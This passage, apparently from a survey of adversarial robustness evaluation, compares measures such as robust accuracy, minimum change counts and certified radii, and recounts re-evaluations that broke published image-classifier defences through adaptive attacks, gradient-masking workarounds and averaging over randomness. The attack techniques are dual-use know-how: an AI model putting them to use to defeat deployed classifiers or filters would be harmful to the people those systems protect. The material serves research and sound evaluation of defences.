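If the tested model's accuracy is 60%, 30% and 0% at three sizes, and the specialist's is 80%, 60% and 40%, the averages are 30% and 60% and the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. With evenly spaced sizes, UAR is approximately the ratio of the areas under the two models' robustness curves. Dividing by the specialist's result also adjusts for some attacks being harder to resist than others.

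OpenAI found a case in which training a model against larger and larger L∞ changes at first improved its accuracy against both L∞ attacks and L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Beyond a certain point, accuracy against L1 attacks fell while accuracy against L∞ attacks stayed about the same. An evaluator who measured only L∞ robustness would have rated the models on either side of that point as equally robust.

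Fog can reverse the ranking of defended and undefended models. Croce and colleagues tested four networks from the leaderboard on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The fog is the same for every model, so this test is milder than an attack that adjusts the fog to fool the model.

| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.00% | 74.4% |
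| Engstrom | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The undefended network is last in one column and first in the other, and the three defended networks also change order. Fog is an unfavourable example for these defences. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across all the types of damage in the same collection. But a developer whose cameras often face fog would choose a poor network by following the leaderboard.

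### The same attack in different code

Rankings can also differ because researchers unintentionally measure different things. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues describe three common inconsistencies. Some researchers report success at a fixed budget and others the median size of the change, so their results can't be compared directly. Software libraries often contain rewritten versions of attacks that nobody has checked against the originals. And some attacks get more computing time than others, for example through repeated restarts.

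To find out how much this matters, they ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving each attack the same limit on model uses and gradient calculations combined. They kept the best change each attack found, whereas many libraries return only the last one. For each network, they recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation budget. They then scored every attack from 0% to 100% by how close its robustness curve came to that record.

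On CIFAR-10, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. If two teams tested identical networks with APGD at the same budget, one using AdvLib and the other ART, the ART team would probably report a much higher robust accuracy, and a reader comparing their papers would think its network was stronger.

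## Should the number of changes be the main measure?

The minimum change count is more practical than robust accuracy in that it can be measured without first choosing a budget. RobustBench's budget of 8/255 is a convention, and the defence that leads at one budget may trail at another. The count's unit is also easier for non-specialists to judge. A bank's fraud team probably knows whether a thief could fake five fields on an application form, but would have little idea how to interpret an L2 distance of 0.5.

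For yes/no features, the other distances add no information beyond the number of changes. Each altered feature moves by 1, so the L∞ distance is 1 however many features change, and the L2 distance is the square root of the count. Word substitutions have no natural size, so without a model of meaning, an evaluator can't say whether replacing "cheap" with "free" is a larger change than replacing it with "blue".

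The count also suits attacks in which each change takes separate effort. Suppose a factory alarm relies on 50 sensors, and an intruder has to break into each one separately. Once inside a sensor, the intruder can send a wildly false reading as easily as a slightly false one, so the number of sensors breached is a good measure of the effort. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) justifies its approach with applications like this, where something limits how many input features an attacker can modify. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defences against small changes study toy games unconnected with any real attack. They exempt earlier work on spam that limited the number of changes, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit.

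Counting changes can also make sense for images. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, consider it unrealistic for an attacker to alter every pixel slightly, as L∞ attacks do. They say that counting changed pixels tests how a model handles failed pixels or a large local change, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windscreen.

### Would a higher count prevent accidental errors?

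Cohen hopes that raising the count to about 10 would have a further benefit, fewer mistakes on data that is adversarial by pure chance.

A simple calculation supports part of the claim. Suppose that a model has 1,000 input elements, that each goes wrong independently with probability 0.01, and that the output flips only if every element of some harmful set of ten goes wrong. For one particular set, the probability is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. But the number of possible sets is

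$$\binom{1000}{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{23}.$$

If $M$ of these sets are harmful, the probability of an accidental error is at most $M \times 10^{-20}$. With $10^{14}$ harmful sets, or about one in every 2.6 billion, the model fails on at most one in a million inputs. If every set of ten is harmful, the model fails whenever ten or more elements go wrong. Ten go wrong on average, so the model fails about 54% of the time.

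A model with a much lower count can therefore be far more reliable against chance faults. If the only harmful set is a single pair of elements, the minimum change count is 2 and the probability of an accidental error is 1 in 10,000. An attacker could still fool this model more easily than the one that fails 54% of the time.

Cohen's claim holds up better if the number of harmful sets can't vary freely. Suppose that any $k$ wrong elements flip the output and that an input has ten faults on average. The probability of an accidental error is then 99.95% for $k = 2$, 54% for $k = 10$ and about 0.3% for $k = 20$. Raising $k$ always helps, but it helps a lot only once $k$ is well above the usual number of faults. Cohen's target of 10 would be generous for an input with one fault on average but poor for an input with ten.

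The figure of $10^{-20}$ rests on two doubtful assumptions, one of which tends to make it too high and the other too low. A fault must usually produce a harmful value as well as occur in a harmful place. If only one faulty value in ten pushes the output the wrong way, the probability for a single set drops to $10^{-30}$. But faults often occur together. A scratch on a lens damages neighbouring pixels at once, so a harmful set of neighbouring pixels may be only slightly less likely than the scratch. A developer who cares about accidents should simulate the faults that the system will encounter, since the error rate can't be predicted from the number of changes alone.

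### Few changes can still be conspicuous

The number of changes doesn't reflect how large each change is. Croce and Hein fooled a network by altering 0.04% of the pixels in one photograph, but the altered pixels stood out because their colours didn't match their surroundings. An attacker who wants to avoid notice may prefer to change more pixels by smaller amounts.

Croce and Hein's remedy is to keep counting pixels but limit how far each one may move. The limit depends on the picture:

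- For each colour of a pixel, compute how much it varies across the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, then do the same vertically.
- Take the smaller of the two variations, so that the limit is zero in a patch of clear sky and along a straight horizontal or vertical edge.
- Let the attacker brighten or darken the pixel in proportion to the square root of that number.

Under these rules, their attack on the same photograph altered 2.7% of the pixels, nearly 70 times as many, and the changes were very hard to see. Such attacks succeeded on only 50% to 70% of images with ordinary networks. Counting only the number of changes makes a model look much weaker than it is against an attacker who has to stay hidden.

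The effect of a limit on size also depends on how many pixels the attacker controls. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tested an undefended network on ImageNet photographs by adding faint watermarks. With a circle of 208 pixels, robust accuracy was 8.8% when each colour value could move by up to 64 steps out of 255, and 44.2% when it could move by only 8. With a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, the figures were 0.6% and 2.0%. An attack can be effective with a few pixels and no limit on size, or with more pixels and a tight limit, so an evaluator who expects stealthy attackers needs both the pixel count and the size limit.

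Many attackers don't need stealth, though. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone illegally streaming a boxing match who has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will put up with odd cropping or a strange border. How visible the changes are doesn't matter in this case, but the number of changes is still a poor measure because cropping a video changes nearly every pixel in one step.

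### Pixels, patches and program features

The number of changes an attack makes can depend on how the input is stored, such as the resolution of an image. Croce and Hein's attack had to change a median of 2 pixels on small CIFAR-10 images and 50 pixels on larger ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet network therefore looks 25 times as strong as the CIFAR-10 network by the count, but half as strong by the share of pixels changed, which was 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. The two networks also differ in design and task, so neither ratio measures the effect of resolution alone.

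Dividing the number of changes by the number of pixels doesn't solve this. *Sparse-PGD* tested traffic-sign networks on 224×224-pixel images with a budget of 600 pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) shrank the same signs to 32×32 and allowed 12 pixels. Both budgets are about 1.2% of the image, but a black-box attack called Sparse-RS succeeded much more often on the small images. The 2025 paper attributes this to the attack having fewer places to search. If that is right, part of the difference comes from the attack rather than the networks. The networks also differed, because the 2025 paper trained new ones.

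Whether the budget counts pixels or colour values also matters. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced that attack, tested budgets of 24 pixels and 24 colour values. A network trained to resist L1 changes held up better than the other networks under both budgets, but its advantage was clearest when the attacker could change only 24 colour values.

These problems don't prevent a fair comparison between two defences on the same images in the same unit. A harder problem is that an attacker may not be able to change the elements separately. Suppose adding one software library to a piece of malware alters three features that a detector checks: the list of libraries, their number and the size of the file. The count is 3, but the attacker has taken only one action. A developer could even double a detector's count by storing every feature twice, without creating any extra work for an attacker.

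The natural reply is to count groups of elements that change together. *Sparse-PGD* defines the grouped count as the smallest number of groups that together contain every changed element. For an image, a group might be a row, a column or a square patch, so that a 5×5 sticker counts as 1 instead of 25. For malware, a group could be everything that one edit to the program alters. The developer then has to know which edits are possible while keeping the program working, which is the constraint that Gilmer and colleagues attach to malware. When groups overlap, the smallest number that covers a change is hard to find. *Sparse-PGD* approximates it with the number of patches its attack selected, which was within about 5% of the true minimum for fewer than five patches.

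Testing grouped changes also exposed a serious measurement error. *Sparse-PGD* trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist scattered pixel changes and reported a robust accuracy of 61.7% when the attacker could change any 20 pixels, but only 46.7% against two 3×3 patches. Two such patches contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who may change any 20 could have used them. The two tests appear to have used the same network, since the reported accuracy without an attack is identical. If so, the network's robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%.

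The gap is far larger for a network trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. Its reported robust accuracy was 61.2% when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but 10.0% against two 10×10 patches, which also contain at most 200 pixels. A search restricted to patches has far fewer options to consider, which seems to have helped the attack much more than the restriction hurt it. *Sparse-PGD* presents its combined attack on scattered pixels as a reliable evaluation, but it evidently isn't reliable for these two networks.

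### Changes that alter the right answer

A model's minimum change count can be too high, as the example of removing "not" from a sentence showed. Let $t(x)$ be the smallest number of changes that would alter the correct answer for input $x$. An ideal classifier's minimum change count is exactly $t(x)$, and any model with a higher count is wrong about at least one altered input.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built attacks that exploit this kind of error. These invariance attacks alter the input so that the correct answer changes but the model's output doesn't. In one example, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly robust model still outputs 3.

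Their automatic attack on MNIST doesn't use the model at all. It works as follows:

- Take a digit, such as an 8, and search the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape.
- Mark the pixels where the two images differ substantially, and divide them into clusters.
- Apply different combinations of the clusters to the original 8.
- Use a model of what digits look like to pick the most convincing result.

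Tramèr and colleagues made 100 such images and mixed them with others for 40 people to label. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. By their account it succeeded on 55 of the 100, with a median of 25 changed pixels. (Their totals for changed, unchanged and disputed images add up to 107. An earlier paper on the experiment, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, gives 48 in its text and 55 in its table, so "about half" is safer.)

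On the successful images, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 80% of the time. A model with a defence designed to limit the effect of a few changed pixels agreed only 38% of the time, and two other defended models agreed 47% and 58%. The comparison is less certain than these figures suggest, because Jacobsen and colleagues report 54% for their undefended model, which is below the 58% of the best defended one. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a series of networks against L1 changes of increasing size, and the networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on these images.

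Certification does not prevent this problem. Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a proven accuracy of 87% under L∞ changes of up to 0.4, and edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. The network's labels matched human labels on 12% of the edited digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network's output would stay the same even on images whose correct label had changed.

One reply is to estimate $t(x)$ for each input and give a model no credit for exceeding it. The estimate has to be separate for each input because Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. The cap would matter for Levine and Feizi's masked MNIST classifier, where the median successful attack changed 31 pixels. In the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered successfully, changing 25 pixels was typically enough to change what people saw.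 These were different images, but a true count near 31 might be no better than one near 25. The classifier's median certificate of 8 pixels is well below either number, so it is much less open to this objection.

Another response would be to replace the count with a distance that matches meaning, so that every image is closer to images with the same correct label than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the original task, because it could be used to classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Training on rotated and shifted images made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large L∞ changes still did worse than an undefended network.

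### Averages that reward easy inputs

A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an infinite count on every input. Recording the count as 0 wherever the model is wrong before the attack removes some of this advantage. With ten equally common classes, this classifier then scores 0 on 90% of inputs, so its median is 0, but its mean is still infinite.

The mean misleads even when every value is finite. Evaluators of randomised smoothing often report the average certified radius, which is the mean size of the L2 change that a smoothed classifier provably withstands, with 0 for misclassified inputs. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct class wins a share $p$ of the noisy copies, the certified radius is

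$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \quad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show that, under this formula, a small increase in $p$ can add as much to the radius as a large one. With $\sigma = 1$, raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, as does raising $p$ from 0 to 76% on a hard image.

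In their simplest example, two classes are equally common. One classifier always outputs the first class, and the other correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image. An evaluator can only estimate $p$ from samples, so the radius also depends on the number of samples. With 50 noisy copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100, the useful classifier has the higher average, 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 or more, the constant classifier's average is higher again.

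Sun and colleagues also showed that a developer can raise the average deliberately. They trained a network on noisy images in the ordinary way, but discarded the hard images partway through, showed the network the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that still caused errors on them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for $\sigma = 0.5$ beside those of CAT-RS, the best earlier method.

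| Training | Average certified radius | Correct without attack | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 1.00 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The method that disregarded hard images has the highest average and the lowest accuracy without an attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the newer methods made real progress at large radii. They object that the average hides the loss at small radii, and that seven of the ten papers they examined closely claimed to lead the field based on this average alone. They recommend publishing the whole distribution of $p$, and calling one model better only if it is ahead at every level from one half to 1.

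Averaging certified pixel counts favours easy images less than averaging L2 radii does. In the masking scheme described earlier, with 45 of 784 pixels visible, the correct class must win more than 55.7% of the masks for a certificate of one pixel. Going from 10 pixels to 11 requires a rise from 94.8% to 98.0%. A given improvement in $p$ therefore adds less than twice as many certified pixels on an easy image as on a hard one, whereas Sun and colleagues found ratios above 1,000 for the L2 radius. On two equally common classes, a constant classifier would average 5.5 pixels, and one that was right on 90% of the masks for every image would average 8. The most serious part of the criticism doesn't apply to this certificate, but an average of 8 could still come from a model that leaves many inputs with no protection.

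### Training against one distance and attacking with another

The choice of main measure would hardly matter if networks that resisted a few large changes also resisted many small ones. *Sparse-PGD* tested one direction of this link by attacking CIFAR-10 networks trained against various kinds of change, with the attacker allowed to alter up to 20 pixels in each image.

| Trained against | Networks | Robust accuracy |
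|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.0% |
| L∞ changes | 4 | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| L2 changes | 4 | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| L1 changes | 2 | 16.8% and 16.9% |
| L0 changes, found with an older attack | 2 | 2.4% and 4.5% |
| L0 changes, found with Sparse-PGD | 2 | 36.2% and 61.7% |

The patch attack lowers the 61.7% figure to 46.7% or less. Training against L∞ or L2 changes gave little protection. L1 training did somewhat better, probably because limiting the total change pushes an attack towards altering fewer pixels. *SparseFool* (2018) had already found that L∞ training only slightly raised the share of pixels its attack needed to change, to 2.44%.

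The two networks trained with the older attack, Croce and Hein's PGD₀, did worse than any of the L∞-trained networks. One kept 61.1% accuracy against PGD₀ but only 4.5% against the combined attack. It had learned to resist one method of searching for sparse changes, but other methods still found changes that fooled it. This may be why *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* concluded that adversarial training alone fails against attackers who change a few elements.

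Training a network against changes to a few pixels also gives it little protection against small changes to many pixels. Croce and Hein attacked CIFAR-10 networks by changing up to 100 pixels, each by an amount small enough to be hard to see. An undefended network kept 27.6% accuracy, and one trained against L0 changes kept 34.6%. Networks trained against L∞ and L2 changes kept 50.4% and 53.2%. When the attack could change 10 pixels by any amount, the L0-trained network kept 46.0%, compared with 10.8% and 13.8% for the other two. The 46.0% is probably too high, because that network's training relied on PGD₀.

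On MNIST, training against L∞ changes made the network more vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. With 15 pixels changed, the strongest attack on each network reduced accuracy to 3.6% on the undefended network and 0% on the L∞-trained one. A developer who chose a defence by its L∞ score could therefore end up more exposed to an attacker who changes a few pixels, and one who chose it by how many changed pixels it withstood could neglect faint changes.

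### When the count deserves first place

The number of changes should be the main measure when each change takes the attacker about the same effort and making a change smaller doesn't make it easier. This is true of hijacked sensors, forged fields on a form, and words in a spam message if the spammer finds them about equally easy to replace. If some changes are much harder than others, a weighted count is better, provided that the evaluator sets the weights before seeing the results. Where one action alters many elements, as with a sticker or a software library, the evaluator should count actions instead of elements. For photographs, when the attacker can change every pixel slightly, L∞ or L2 distance is the better main measure, and the count should be reported alongside it.

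A comparison of defences must use the same inputs in the same encoding, and the number of changes must stay below the point where the correct answer changes. For a spam filter, this means checking that the altered message still advertises the product. The evaluator should also publish the whole robustness curve, which shows how many inputs an attacker can make the system get wrong with a single change.

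Finally, the bounds must be tight enough to separate the defences. They often are for small voting systems and linear filters. A count without a certificate is too uncertain to decide between two defences for large image networks, where patches of 200 pixels reduced a reported 61.2% to 10.0%.

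## What does full knowledge of the defence do to a measured value?

An evaluator who has a model's weights can still report a badly wrong value, because an attack that ignores how the defence works may miss adversarial examples that are easy to find. The toy classifier from earlier illustrates this. It doubles the third of four numbers, subtracts the other three, and outputs "spam" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2), an attacker had to move every number by 0.2 to flip the output.

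Suppose a developer adds a defence that rounds each number to the nearest tenth before scoring it. A gradient attack measures how the score changes when each number changes slightly. Rounding removes these slight changes, so the attack has no direction to follow and stays at the original input. But (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4) still flips the output. The rounding even makes the classifier weaker, because moving each number by slightly more than 0.15 is now enough to flip the output, since 0.351 rounds up to 0.4 and 0.749 rounds down to 0.7.

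An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by computing the score with the rounding in place and the slopes as if the rounding did nothing. The slopes are then −1, −1, 2 and −1, which point the right way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The technique requires a smooth function that behaves roughly like the part of the defence that blocks the gradient.

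Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluator has to redesign the attack.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Rounding is one cause of gradient masking. Randomness is another, because the slope for one random draw may be misleading for the next. A defence that runs many calculations in sequence can also cause masking, by making the slopes shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in networks with none of these features, where every step has a usable slope. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

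Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- An attack that uses only the model's outputs beats one that also uses its gradients.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate.
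- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.

The last sign is the easiest to check. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier can give that image only one answer, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a defence whose developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. They had presented the same results as evidence against masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The figure was too high because a series of logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable.

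The sign still appears in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial machine learning to voting, let attacks change each pixel to any value in its range. One attack left a network with 16% accuracy when the correct figure was 0%.

A result with none of these signs can still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning in the published tests of *The Odds are Odd*, a method for detecting adversarial examples, but then built an attack that it never detected.

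### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the developers had chosen. The table gives the robust accuracy for some of them.

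| Defence | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (writes each pixel value as a row of 0s and 1s) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations (the strongest of five) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up. One of them, ordinary adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget as thermometer encoding. The published accuracy of 80% for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training would have led a reader to prefer the combination, although adversarial training alone was better. In the developers' own results, adversarial examples made on a different model had reduced the combination's accuracy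 to 67%, which was a warning sign.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and found stronger attacks on all of them.

| Defence | Measure | Claimed | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Robust accuracy | 57% | under 5% |
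| Ensemble Diversity | Robust accuracy | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup Inference | Robust accuracy | about 57% | 43.9% |
| The Odds are Odd | Attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |

Some of these attacks needed a new idea about the defence. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network, so a tiny change to the input can switch many values on or off. This makes a slope computed at one point useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slopes at 20,000 random points around the image to find a direction that held over a wider area.

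Other attacks only had to run for longer. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers. In its original evaluation, the main attacks stopped after ten steps. Larger steps reduced its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one reduced it to 0%.

One of the 13 defences, meant to resist changes to a few pixels, compresses each image to its strongest frequencies and rebuilds it before classifying it. Its developers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. However, they had made their adversarial examples on the undefended network, without accounting for the compression, and then passed them through it. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the network together, the median attack changed 14.8 pixels, against 15 for a network with no defence. They had already doubted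 the claim because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

These 22 defences aren't a random sample, so the share that failed doesn't show how many published defences would fail. The new figures are only upper bounds on robustness. For Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, Tramèr and colleagues stopped the attack early because it took so much computing. By then the accuracy was within two points of the 42.5% the network had without the defence.

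### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. They used no adversarial training, yet the CIFAR-10 result was close to the best on the RobustBench leaderboard. Adding light adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%.

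The defence copies each image at four resolutions, from 32×32 pixels down to 4×4, adds noise, small shifts and colour changes, and feeds all the copies together into a network. It also attaches a separate classifier to several of the network's inner layers, because an attack that changes the final output from "dog" to "car" often leaves the inner-layer classifiers still predicting "dog".

A rule called CrossMax combines these classifiers' scores. It shifts each classifier's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts the scores for each class so that the highest is 0. In the released code, the final score for a class is the third-highest of the classifiers' shifted scores for that class. A single classifier's extreme score therefore can't decide the answer, though it could if the defence averaged the scores.

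Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another argument for the defence. When they altered an image to raise the score of a chosen class, the changes looked like that class to a person. Many robust networks have this property, and the two researchers hypothesised that any network with it would be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first ran two existing tests for masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they switched off the randomness. They then retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the original attack. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that an image had none.

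They next trained the defence using its developers' code and built a stronger attack in stages. Each figure is the accuracy on 100 images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, developed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With slopes averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
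| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest fall on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while developing the attack. The resulting images still fooled the complete defence, including CrossMax. Many of the successful changes were recognisable to people, so the defence did have the property that had seemed to support it, but that didn't make it robust.

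With only 100 images, the final figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claim for this version. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the versions that scored 72% and 78% because the developers hadn't released them. The one with adversarial training may well keep some real robustness from that training.

An earlier version of the re-evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, had invalid results because its attack could change an image by ten times the budget. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort discovered the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

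### Estimating the distance without an attack

If weak attacks are the problem, an evaluator might prefer a measure that doesn't use one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates the smallest distance from the steepness of the model's scores. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the model's current answer minus the score of a rival class, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ anywhere near $x$. Since $g$ can't fall faster than $L$, the rival can't win unless the input moves by at least

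$$\frac{g(x)}{L}.$$

Without the rounding, the toy classifier has a margin of 1. If every number may move at once, its score falls by at most 5 per unit of L∞ distance, so the formula gives the exact answer, 1/5 = 0.2. For L2 distance, the steepest slope is $\sqrt{7}$, and the formula correctly gives $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$.

The slope of a neural network varies from place to place, and finding the true maximum is impractical for a large one. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

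- Pick 1,024 random points near the input, compute the slope at each, and keep the steepest.
- Repeat this 500 times.
- Fit a statistical distribution for extreme values to the 500 results, and take its upper limit as $L$.

The formula would give a certificate if it used the true $L$, but an estimate of $L$ gives no such guarantee, and the original experiments already contained counterexamples. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the L2 score was larger than the change made by a successful attack for up to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues note that the difference was fairly small. The method also doesn't apply to L0 distance, so it can't estimate the minimum number of changes.

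Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that masking can defeat CLEVER just as it defeats attacks. With the rounding added to the toy classifier, every sampled slope is 0, so the score appears constant. CLEVER would then return the largest value it allows, which was 5 in the original experiments. The true smallest L∞ distance is just over 0.15.

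Goodfellow's rounding example has sudden jumps, which the theory behind CLEVER excludes. He therefore replaced each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp, which the theory allows. Random points almost never land on a ramp, so the sampled slopes are still 0. He was more worried about unnoticed failures. The computer's own rounding of numbers can also erase slopes, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

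Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for developers who know how their own defence works and can compute the slopes as if the rounding weren't there, as in an adaptive attack. They tried this on 100 ImageNet photographs. For a random target class, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 when the network stored colours more coarsely, and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither defence inflated the score.

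That answers the objection when the developer knows about the masking, a case in which Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates. When nobody has noticed the masking, a high score is still as doubtful as a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

### Knowing the method but not the random draws

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an input. In the threat model that Athalye and colleagues use, a white-box attacker knows how the defence makes these choices, including the probability of each, but not which choice it will make next.

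When a defence makes random choices, the minimum change count can depend on whether the attacker knows those choices in advance. Suppose a mail system picks one of three spam filters at random for each email. Removing word A gets the email past the first filter only, removing word B past the second only, and removing word C past the third only. A spammer who knew which filter was coming would need one change, but one who knows the filters and not which will be picked needs three to be sure of getting through, or two for a probability of two thirds. The count for a random defence therefore depends on how often the attack must succeed, which the evaluator has to state.

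The extra protection also depends on the spammer having only one attempt. A spammer who makes one change and keeps resending the email will get through after three attempts on average.

A secret key works differently, because the system makes the random choice once and keeps it. If the mail system chose one filter at installation, the spammer could send three emails, each with a different word removed, and see which arrived. Removing the same word would then get every similar email through. This key fails the standard for secrets described earlier, because queries reveal it.

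Output randomisation adds fresh noise to the scores that a model returns. It can hinder an attacker who has no gradients and estimates the slopes by comparing the scores of slightly different inputs. Suppose that altering one pixel changes a score by 0.01, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single comparison is then useless. But if the attacker averages 5,000 answers for each of the two images, the noise in the difference falls to

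$$0.1 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5000}} = 0.002,$$

a fifth of the change the attacker is looking for. The noise has made the attack slower without making the smallest successful change any larger. An attacker with the weights doesn't even need the averaging, since the slopes of the model without noise are available directly.

When the random step comes before or inside the network, a white-box attacker needs to compute the slopes for several random draws at each step of the attack and follow their mean. One of the 2018 defences resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. An attack can average over a sample of the roughly 12,500 possible arrangements, although the defence's developers had called an attack on a large number of them computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues made the network give a chosen wrong answer for every image they tested, even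 when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness while it runs. The original evaluation of Mixup Inference instead ran several attacks that each ignored most of the randomness, then averaged the altered images. Combining failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over a fresh set of random draws at every step of the attack.

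Randomness can also add mistakes. One defence in the 2020 re-evaluation misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, and the misclassified images differed on each run. An attacker could submit the same unaltered image repeatedly until the defence got it wrong.

### Which measures masking can inflate

Gradient masking can distort any value that depends on an attack's search, including robust accuracy, average distances, attack success rate, adversarial hypervolume, sparsity, and a minimum change count that comes from a gradient attack. It does not distort the share of random changes that a model withstands, because measuring that share requires no gradients.

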